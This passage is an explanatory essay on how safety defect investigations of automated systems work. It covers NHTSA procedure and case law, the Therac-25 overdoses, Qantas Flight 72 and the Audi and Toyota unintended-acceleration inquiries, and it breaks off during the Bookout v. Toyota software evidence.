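# What defect investigations of automated systems have concluded, and why

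## How a safety defect investigation works

A safety defect investigation is an official inquiry into whether a product has a fault so dangerous that its maker must repair it or take it off the market. For road vehicles in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs these inquiries through its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI). Its powers come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). NHTSA does not approve a car's design before sale, so its investigators work on vehicles that people are already driving. If they find a defect, the maker normally issues a recall, notifying owners and fixing the fault free of charge. The fix may be a new part or, for software, an over-the-air update sent to the car remotely.

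### From complaint to order

Most cases begin with complaints from vehicle owners. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed a closer look. Manufacturers also submit quarterly data on injury claims, property damage, warranty repairs and dealer reports. ODI's screeners set aside complaints about upholstery or road surfaces and look for the same failure recurring in the same model. No fixed number of reports triggers an investigation, according to the agency's archived web page *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.

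ODI staff choose which patterns deserve a formal case by placing each one on a risk matrix of severity and frequency. Severity depends partly on whether a driver would notice the fault coming. In NHTSA's published generic version, a fault that could kill without warning reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels. A fault that could kill but gives noticeable warning reaches it only at the fourth level, and one that causes minor injuries never reaches it.

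The first formal stage is the preliminary evaluation. An investigator publishes a short opening document, which ODI calls a resume, and sends the maker an information request, a letter demanding complaints, claims, crash reports and technical details of the suspect system. The maker's files matter because owners tend to complain to the company rather than the government. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) compiled the records of 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between January 2009 and May 2021. By the time an investigation closed, the maker had received an average of 253 complaints about the suspected fault, and NHTSA had received an average of 93.

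If those files do not resolve the case, ODI upgrades it to an engineering analysis. This lets investigators request data on comparable vehicles from rival makers, inspect crashed cars and commission tests at NHTSA's research centre. In undated slides, NHTSA gave itself four months for a preliminary evaluation and twelve for an engineering analysis, but Damavandi and Astvansh found that they took an average of 203 and 539 days, respectively.

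When the evidence indicates a safety defect and the maker has not acted, ODI may convene a panel of NHTSA experts and then send a recall request letter. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can move to a formal decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the government must notify the maker as soon as it makes an initial decision that a defect exists, share the information behind that decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The maker can respond with its own evidence. NHTSA may then order a recall, and if the maker still refuses, the Department of Justice can sue in court, where a judge hears the evidence afresh.

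Very few cases go through every stage. ODI handled 966 recalls in 2019 but needed only 88 formal investigations. NHTSA attributed this to regular talks with manufacturers, who often recalled vehicles before an investigation opened.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The usual data work poorly for automated driving because makers' quarterly reports do not show which vehicles have automation, and they cover a death only if someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. So in 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes on an ongoing basis. The order covers makers of driver assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human to supervise (Level 2 on the industry's SAE scale). It also covers makers and operators of automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which drive without a supervising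 human in the car.

The third amended version took effect on June 16, 2025, and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe its terms. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. Operators of those systems must report lesser property damage by the fifteenth of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their vehicle struck the other vehicle.

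The earlier version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA lengthened the deadline because its own follow-up often took several days to begin. It estimates that complying with the amended order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and has asked for a three-year extension on these terms. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that only disables the car, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised. This matters more to defect investigations than the longer deadline, because a series of such crashes could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so investigators need mileage from another source to calculate a crash rate.

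### How a case can end

A case, or a request for one, can end in several ways:

- ODI closes the investigation and the maker does nothing. This happened in 268 of the 577 investigations that Damavandi and Astvansh studied.
- The maker recalls the vehicles itself, usually after ODI has shown it the evidence. The other 309 investigations led to at least one recall. People call these recalls voluntary, though the law obliges a maker to report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of it.
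- NHTSA makes a formal finding and orders a recall, which is rare.
- NHTSA denies a defect petition, a request from a member of the public for an investigation or recall. Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement*, the agency has 120 days to decide and must publish its reasons if it refuses.

When ODI closes a case without a recall, the closing document usually includes a disclaimer. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed an investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla cars, uses the standard wording that closure is not "a finding by NHTSA that a safety-related defect does not exist". The disclaimer follows from the question investigators set out to answer, which is whether the evidence is strong enough to support a recall. If it is not, the product may be sound, the failures may be too few so far, or the data may be too poor, and the process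 does not require anyone to determine which.

NHTSA also has reason to avoid declaring vehicles free of defects, since it may need to act on them later. Around 1970 it examined carburettors that were causing engine fires in GM cars and decided not to order a notice to owners, largely because GM predicted that the failures would decline. The prediction was wrong, and NHTSA issued the order in 1974. If it had certified the cars as free of defects the first time, it would have had to explain in court why it had changed its finding.

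### The legal test for a defect

The Safety Act requires a manufacturer to act when a vehicle has a defect and the defect is related to safety, and the government must prove both. The Act doesn't define either term closely. The working definitions come from lawsuits that General Motors fought in the 1970s in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about wheels that broke on pickup trucks, the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes any abuse and neglect that a maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary ageing do not count, because parts such as tyres inevitably wear out. The court rejected GM's argument that a part is not defective if it fails only when owners ignore the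 manual, which GM said they had done by overloading the trucks with campers. It also rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures proves a defect whatever the cause.

The D.C. Circuit set a low threshold for "significant". It meant any number of failures that is more than trivial, taking into account the part's failure rate, the rates of comparable parts and how much safe driving depends on the part. In this case, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 broken wheels. GM had fitted 810,000 wheels of this type, so the proven failures came to about one in 1,860, which the court thought was clearly enough.

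The burden of proof starts with the government, which must show a significant number of failures on the balance of probabilities. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to explain why the failures happened, and courts presume they happened in normal use. The maker can then win by proving that owners abused the vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen, such as loading these trucks to 12,000 pounds. GM got a trial on that question because some owners' statements described heavy overloads, even though its lawyer had earlier conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The federal trial court in Washington (D.D.C.) later restated the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987): a non-trivial number of failures creates a presumption that the whole class of vehicles is defective, and the maker must rebut it.

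The other half of the test is whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk of future harm. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) dealt with a steering part, the pitman arm, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for those cars as for the neighbouring model years. Its expert calculated that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries and almost certainly no deaths. The majority held that the risk was unreasonable regardless of this estimate, because the pitman arms had broken while people were driving and a broken one meant loss of control. Judge Harold Leventhal, dissenting in part, would have let GM try to show that the arms broke only at parking speeds, where losing the steering might be harmless.

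The carburettor case reached the same court that year. GM admitted the defect, and its records showed at least 665 engine fires, but it predicted no more than three further injuries. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit said that for a hazard like this even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many, because Congress wanted to prevent injuries rather than wait for them. That statement has limited reach, because the defect was undisputed, the hazard was a sudden fire, and everyone agreed that more fires would come. When a fault leaves the driver in control, NHTSA has to forecast more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths, which can be hard.

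### Software and foreseeable misuse

These precedents concern metal parts, but NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin how it would apply them to automated vehicles. The agency treats software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment, and defines software broadly enough to include "programs, instructions, code, and data". If investigators know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road. If they do not know the cause, they can rely on how often the system fails and, where appropriate, how that compares with similar vehicles.

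The bulletin also applies the 1975 ruling on owner abuse to how people use automation. NHTSA gave the example of an electronic gear selector that provides no tactile feedback, so a driver may get out believing the car is in park. If the design does not guard against that mistake with a warning or by immobilising the car, it may pose an unreasonable risk. A system that lets the driver give up control may also pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for the driver being distracted when they have to take control back.

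The bulletin's idea is a fair extension of the case law, since the court stressed in 1975 that Congress meant to protect careless owners as well as careful ones. But the bulletin has no legal force, and a maker could still argue that a driver who stops watching the road altogether has gone beyond foreseeable misuse. NHTSA relied on the idea in its second investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), Tesla filed a recall after ODI discussed its findings with the company, so the agency never had to defend the argument in court.

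### Written code and learned behaviour

Software's behaviour can come from rules a programmer wrote or from training on data, and the difference affects what an investigator can prove.

If a car has a written rule to unlock the doors when the speed reads zero, a speed sensor that fails on a motorway and reports zero will unlock them at 60 miles an hour. An engineer can find the line of code, reproduce the fault by disconnecting the sensor on a test car, and identify every other car with that line and no second check on speed. NHTSA would then have its root cause and would not need to wait for an injury.

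Suppose a camera system learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of pictures, hardly any of which showed a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. It encounters one at dusk, gives a low score to "person", and does not brake. This behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that training adjusted together, not from a rule that a programmer wrote, so an investigator cannot find the fault by reading the weights one by one. The investigator can test the system on many similar scenes, with bigger boards, other colours and better light, and count how often it misses the person. These tests give a failure rate only for the scenes that somebody thought to try. Retraining may fix the fault, but it can also change how the system responds to scenes that it used to handle well.

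Learned behaviour counts as software under NHTSA's definition, and the law does not require a root cause. In practice, though, learned behaviour tends to make investigators rely on the performance record, which leads to arguments about how many failures are enough to show a defect and which vehicles make a fair comparison. Many systems combine learned behaviour with written rules, using trained networks to interpret the camera images and rules to determine what the car does next.

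### Other kinds of inquiry

The same crash can lead to several inquiries, and their answers may differ because they are answering different questions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aviation accidents, selected road crashes and some other transportation accidents. It determines a probable cause, often with contributing factors such as poor training or weak oversight, and recommends changes. It does not assign blame or liability, and US law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. Accident boards in other countries follow a similar principle for aircraft under an international convention. Because the NTSB does not have to prove a legal defect, it can criticise the driver, the maker and the regulator in a single report. However, it cannot order a recall, and recipients can reject its recommendations.

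Aviation authorities have more power over a product than NHTSA does, and they have it earlier. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly it. After that, even while investigators are still looking for the cause of a problem, it can order every operator to inspect or modify aircraft of that design, or ground the whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. NHTSA has no routine way to keep a car model off the road while it investigates.

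Courts decide whether a company must compensate someone or, in a criminal case, whether it is guilty. A civil jury considers a particular injury and may divide the fault between the driver and the maker. In the wheels case, GM argued that "defect" in the Safety Act should have its product-liability meaning. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the Act adds a preventive duty to ordinary liability law. A jury can therefore find a maker liable over a system that NHTSA has investigated and taken no action on, and an injured driver does not win a lawsuit just because there was a recall.

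## Investigations that found the software fault: Therac-25 and Qantas Flight 72

The best evidence of a software fault comes from reproducing it, or from tracing it from a recording through the code to the injury. Investigators managed this with the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s and the airliner on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008. Both machines ran on rules that programmers had written, and some questions remained unanswered in both cases.

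### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It could fire electrons at shallow tumours or convert the beam into X-rays for deeper ones. A rotating turntable moved equipment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electrons out or a target and filter for X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current because the filter absorbed most of the beam. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get a massive overdose.

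AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software, which one programmer had written over several years, reusing older routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s at four clinics overdosed six patients, three of whom died of complications. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

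The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal single dose is about 200. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not.

Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept stopping and showing that it had delivered no dose, so the operator kept pressing the proceed key. AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected one of the microswitches that sensed the turntable's position, changed how the machine read them, and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Yet AECL admitted in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that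 it was not sure of the cause.

When a patient at the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff discounted the machine as the cause of the burn because of the claimed improvement. They X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

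In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up for help when the second dose hit him. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found no such problem, and the hospital resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and the machine overdosed another man, who died within three weeks.

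### Reproducing Malfunction 54

The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they got the message to appear, and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription. Hager practised until he could trigger it at will, and measured a dose of more than 4,000 rads. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be faster. The company then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

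The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program running at the same time act in an unlucky order. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The operator entered "x", filled in the other settings and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software marked data entry as complete.
2. One routine read the mode, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
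3. The routine was meant to keep checking for edits during this time. But it checked only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared that flag after the first of several delays.
4. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The screen showed "e", and a separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine finished, found data entry marked complete and moved on without reading the mode again. The beam still had its X-ray settings.

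The software did not check for a mismatch between the beam and the turntable. The beam was too strong for the machine's radiation detectors, so they gave a low reading and the operator saw an underdose reported.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used the machine. He traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. This is good evidence for Leveson and Turner's view that the coding error mattered less than AECL's decision to rely on software for safety.

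### A second fault and the FDA's response

On April 15, 1986, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On May 2, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and required a corrective action plan, which AECL had to revise five times. When the FDA asked for a software test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed.

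The revisions were still under way in January 1987 when a Therac-25 overdosed another patient in Yakima. This time the cause was a software counter. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and a light showed where the beam would land. When the operator pressed "set", the turntable was supposed to return to a treatment position. While the machine waited, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to the counter on each pass. The software checked the turntable's position only if the counter was above zero.

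The counter occupied one byte of memory, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path. The doctors had prescribed 86 rads, but the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce this accident, and their tests showed the machine working normally. But the operator had forgotten to remove a sheet of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another sheet with the turntable in the mirror position, and the two films appeared to match. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL examined the software and found the fault in the counter. It repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value above zero on each pass.

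The FDA now doubted that fixing known errors would be enough. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that there might be other software faults that could cause serious injury. On February 10 the agency asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatments, and the restriction lasted until August. The final plan included a circuit, independent of the software, that would cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a separate turntable sensor, which a consultant had recommended after the 1985 Hamilton accident. These protections would work even against undiscovered errors.

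### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, and 12 people in all were seriously injured.

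The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's counterpart to the NTSB, published the findings of its investigation in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). Two minutes before the first dive, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending short spikes of false values, some of them for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that angle is too high, the wing can stall, so the A330's flight computers push the nose down.

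For most measurements, the flight computers used the middle of the three units' values, so a single bad unit had little effect. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right of the fuselage, where a sideslip could distort both readings. The computers therefore averaged units 1 and 2 and applied a filter:

- If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
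- If a unit's value was wrong for more than one second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took one new average without comparing the three values or limiting how far the result could jump.

The weakness was in the last step. A spike shorter than a second would start the 1.2-second hold without disqualifying the unit, and if another spike was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted it. In the first dive, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26. Two protective functions then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, one by four degrees and the other by six.

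The flight data supporting this account were incomplete, because the unit sent out 16 angle-of-attack values a second and the flight data recorder kept only one of those each second. Airbus used simulations to fill the gap and found that the pilots' inputs could not explain the elevator movements, but that a false value of 26 degrees lasting about 0.4 seconds after the hold would produce the first dive. Its engineers needed at least four spikes to match the second dive. The fault messages from the flight also fitted this account. The ATSB therefore inferred the exact timing of the spikes, but the inference is strong because the simulated movements matched the recorded ones and the ATSB had ruled out turbulence, the pilots and a mechanical fault.

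The ATSB could call this a "design limitation" without knowing what had gone wrong inside the air data unit, because the computers would have responded the same way to the same false values whatever produced them. It concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but never learned what triggered this. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that many people suspected a nearby naval radio station. The ATSB found that unlikely, along with a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and other sources of interference. It could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The unit had stored no fault messages and worked normally after a restart, so investigators had no record of its internal state and no failure they could repeat.

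The finding also did not depend on how often the problem occurred. This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate that met the certification rules for a failure of this severity. If this had happened in a car, NHTSA would have had only one failure to count, but it could have relied on the known root cause instead.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of this failure. In December 2008 a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The pilots switched off its air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later rewrote the filter without the 1.2-second hold.

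### How much of this was luck

The Therac-25 investigation depended on a lot of luck. Two accidents happened within three weeks at the same hospital, where the operator remembered her keystrokes and the physicist, Hager, was willing to spend hours repeating them. Leveson and Turner think that without Hager, it might have taken even longer to understand the software problems. In Marietta, investigators had no record to work from because the treatment printout was switched off.

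His reproduction proved that the machine could deliver an overdose and showed how the Tyler accidents had happened, but it did not explain the earlier accidents. An FDA official thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, but Leveson and Turner say no one can establish which errors injured the first three patients. Failure to reproduce a fault proves much less. AECL's engineers could not reproduce one after the first Tyler accident or at Yakima, though both machines had dangerous software errors. NASA's engineers faced the same difficulty when they studied Toyota's throttle controls.

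Chance played a much smaller part in the flight recording, because aviation rules require airliners to carry recorders. AECL told hospitals that the Therac-25 lacked the memory to keep a log for diagnosing faults. The closest thing to a recording at Yakima was the forgotten film.

The code in both systems was readable because programmers had written the rules. AECL, however, refused to give hospitals the source code, and outsiders relied on the company's own description of the errors. AECL became more helpful once Hager could show the fault on demand and the FDA had to approve the company's repairs. Airbus helped from early on, and its engineers identified the pattern of spikes that could defeat the filter. The ATSB could not have ordered the redesign, although European and Australian regulators made Airbus's emergency procedure compulsory.

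Even with good records and a willing manufacturer, someone has to decide that a failure is worth investigating. In September 2006, the same air data unit on the same A330 produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes without affecting the flight. Maintenance staff realigned and tested it, and found no further problem. The ATSB thought it reasonable that nobody investigated further, because airliners often have equipment faults and carry spare units to cope with them. The weakness in the filter went unnoticed for another two years, until two spikes occurred with the timing needed to expose it.

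## Sudden unintended acceleration in Audi, Toyota and Tesla cars

Drivers of all three makes generally reported that the car surged forward on its own, usually while they were parking, and that the brakes seemed not to work. Investigators could rarely reproduce the surge, and many of the crashes had no recording. US regulators concluded each time that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake, an error known as pedal misapplication. They reached this conclusion for the Audi 5000 by ruling out other explanations. For Toyota they also had data from some crash recorders, and for Tesla they relied mainly on the cars' own logs.

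### The Audi 5000 and the Silver Book

In the 1980s, drivers blamed sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 for about 700 accidents and six deaths. In November 1986, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi's accelerator pedal moving down by itself, but an expert witness against the company had rigged the car to do it.

NHTSA asked the Transportation Systems Center, a federal research laboratory, to study ten car models with high complaint rates. John Pollard and Donald Sussman published the results in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), which became known as the Silver Book. It defines sudden acceleration as a powerful surge from a standstill or very low speed "accompanied by an apparent loss of braking effectiveness". NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) repeats this definition.

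Pollard and Sussman reasoned that for a defect to make a car behave like this, the throttle would have to open wide and the brakes would have to fail at the same time. The brakes on these cars could hold them still even with the engine at full power, and a brake failure bad enough to prevent that should leave damage for a mechanic to find. Cruise control was the main system that could open the throttle wide, and it would take more than one fault to make it do so. Unrelated faults were very unlikely to strike the engine and the brakes in the same few seconds and then disappear. Pressing the accelerator by mistake explained both the open throttle and the apparent brake failure, because a driver who thinks they are braking will press harder as the car speeds up. Unless there were signs of a stuck throttle or faulty cruise control, Pollard and Sussman called pedal misapplication "the inescapable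 conclusion".

The Silver Book did not entirely clear the Audi. Some versions of its idle stabiliser, which controlled the engine's speed when the driver's foot was off the accelerator, had faults that could make the engine race and the car briefly accelerate at up to 0.3 g, about as hard as a car that reaches 60 miles an hour in nine seconds. The researchers thought this could not cause a crash by itself, but might startle a driver into stamping on the wrong pedal. They also found that the Audi's pedals and seating position differed from those of larger American cars, which might confuse drivers new to the car.

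A crash attributed to "driver error" could therefore also have involved a surge that began with a mechanical or electronic fault, and a pedal layout that made the error more likely. Audi's main remedy was consistent with this explanation. In 1987 it began recalling cars to fit a shift lock, which stopped drivers from moving the gear lever out of park without pressing the brake. The lock could prevent many of these crashes without repairing any fault in the throttle.

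The argument by elimination depends on the evidence about possible faults, and manufacturers held some of that evidence. Safety Research & Strategies' *How Ford Concealed Evidence of Electronically-Caused UA and What it Means Today* describes an internal review at Ford in the 1980s. According to this account, Ford's field engineers often blamed the cruise control's electronics, none of their reports identified driver error, and Ford did not share the pattern with NHTSA. Safety Research & Strategies is a consultancy that has worked for lawyers suing carmakers, so it has an interest too. If its account is right, the Silver Book lacked evidence about the system it identified as most capable of opening the throttle. Even so, the field engineers' diagnoses could have been wrong.

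NHTSA later refused a petition to reopen the study, after discussing the methods with staff who had worked on the original research and searching its database for newer complaints (NHTSA, 2000).

### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

Unintended acceleration became an issue again when a California Highway Patrol officer and members of his family died in a runaway Lexus, a Toyota brand, on August 28, 2009. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles for two mechanical defects: floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and pedals that could stick. Many people also suspected the electronics, and in March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to investigate them.

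Toyota introduced its electronic throttle in the 2002 Camry. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. In the new system, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the valve, and a motor moves it.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) lists a team of 33 engineers and scientists, with specialists in electronics, software, materials and human factors. They had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs and source code, and NHTSA gave them six cars it had bought from owners who had complained. They focused on the 2005 Camry because it shared parts with earlier and later versions.

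The team began with the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA received from 2000 to 2010 about all makes of vehicle. Experts identified 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. Complaints rose after publicity about the problem, but did not rise consistently when Toyota switched its models to the electronic throttle. More than half described a surge of unknown cause that would need the throttle to open by more than 25 degrees.

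The engineers then drew fault trees. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome, here an open throttle that the driver did not ask for, and works down through its possible causes. The branches included the pedal sensors, the throttle motor, idle control, cruise control and the power supply. They were looking for a fault that could open the throttle wide without triggering a trouble code, because mechanics had usually found no code after the reported incidents.

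Toyota's design made such a fault difficult. The pedal had two position sensors, and if one failed, the computer normally limited the throttle to about 18 degrees. If either sensor showed a released pedal, the computer cut fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions a minute. NASA found two hypothetical ways past these protections:

- Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal. Both would need resistances within a precise range and would have to occur in the right sequence.
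- The main processor could malfunction and open the throttle while still running the fuel injection and ignition properly, without the monitoring system noticing.

The team found part of the first scenario in a real car. A pedal from one complainant's vehicle contained tin whiskers, tiny conductive crystals that can grow from tin-plated surfaces. One whisker had partly short-circuited the two sensor signals. With a specific second fault, this could in theory have led to unintended acceleration. But NASA expected such shorts to leave trouble codes, at least the first time the driver started the car, and the expected pattern did not appear in Toyota's warranty records. The team measured the six complainants' cars and did not find the resistances the scenario required.

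The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code for the second scenario. They ran automated tools on it, used a program called SPIN to check its logic for dangerous sequences, and built mathematical models of the throttle functions, which they compared with real components on a test bench. They found no path that would open the throttle in this way. They also exposed all six cars to radio waves and electrical disturbances well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none raced.

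In the Toyota investigation, NASA found no electrical path by which a throttle fault could disable the brakes. However, an engine with a wide-open throttle does not replenish the vacuum that helps the driver press the brake pedal, so pumping the pedal repeatedly can use it up. NHTSA tested a V6 Camry with the vacuum depleted and the throttle open to 35 degrees. At speeds up to 30 miles an hour, 112 pounds of force on the pedal still slowed the car at 0.25 g. A driver could therefore find the brakes much weaker than usual even if they had no fault.

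### What NASA did and did not rule out

NASA did not find that the electronics were a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. It warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that software this complex had no errors. Its engineers could not observe what was happening inside the engine computer's hardware, and they did not study faults that might arise if the software ran short of time. They did find several electronic faults that could open the throttle by less than five degrees, and one that could make it jump to 15 degrees in certain conditions, though releasing the accelerator would end the surge.

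Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was far more definite when he presented the results on February 8, 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said, although the investigation had only failed to find one. NHTSA stayed closer to the evidence in its own report, writing that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of incidents involving large throttle openings.

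NHTSA attributed most surges from low speed to pedal misapplication. When it inspected cars that had crashed in 2010, the event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around an impact, indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and braked late or not at all. The one exception was a crash involving a trapped pedal. NHTSA thought trapped pedals were also the most likely cause of the rarer and more dangerous incidents in which a car ran away at high speed for a long time. The recorder data provided stronger evidence than only ruling out other causes, but NASA could not confirm that the data were accurate because it had not studied the recorders' reliability.

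Safety Research & Strategies (2011) replied that Toyota's mechanical repairs seemed to address only a small share of the incidents. That is true, but if most of the other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, repairs to mats and pedals would not have prevented those incidents.

For the 2012 National Academies report *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, read hundreds of owners' complaints and examined how NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation had handled its investigations. Its task did not include testing rival theories of what had caused the surges. The committee thought NHTSA had been justified in closing the Toyota investigation, but it was troubled that the agency had been unable to answer questions about electronics convincingly without outside help. Software errors and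 intermittent electrical faults may leave no physical trace, so inspecting a car after a crash may not reveal them. The committee recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of technical advisers and ensure that all new vehicles had event data recorders.

### The software evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when, she said, it would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the tyres left long skid marks before the car hit an embankment. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died of her injuries, and Bookout spent two months recovering.

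The case went to trial in Oklahoma City in 2013. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code with colleagues for about 18 months under tight security. He told the jury that the code contained errors and that its protections were too weak to catch them.

The engine computer switched rapidly between small programs called tasks. Barr focused on one that he called Task X because Toyota considered its real name confidential. Task X calculated how far to open the throttle. If it stopped while the rest of the computer kept running, an event known as task death, the throttle could stay open at the last angle Task X had calculated, and releasing the accelerator would not close it. Task X also ran many of the fail-safe checks and helped record trouble codes, so task death could disable some of the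 protections against a runaway throttle and leave no code for a mechanic to find.

Barr said that a change to a single bit of memory could stop the task. Toyota duplicated many important values so that the computer could detect corruption, and this had reassured NASA. But Barr found that some critical values had no duplicates, including the operating system's list of which tasks should run. The 2005 Camry also lacked memory hardware that could detect and correct such errors, although Toyota had led NASA to believe that the car had it.

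Barr also described a way for the software to corrupt its own memory. Programs store temporary data in an area called the stack. If the stack overflows, it overwrites the adjacent memory, which in this case held unprotected operating system data. Toyota had estimated that the software used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated that it could use 94%, not counting functions that called themselves, which could use more.

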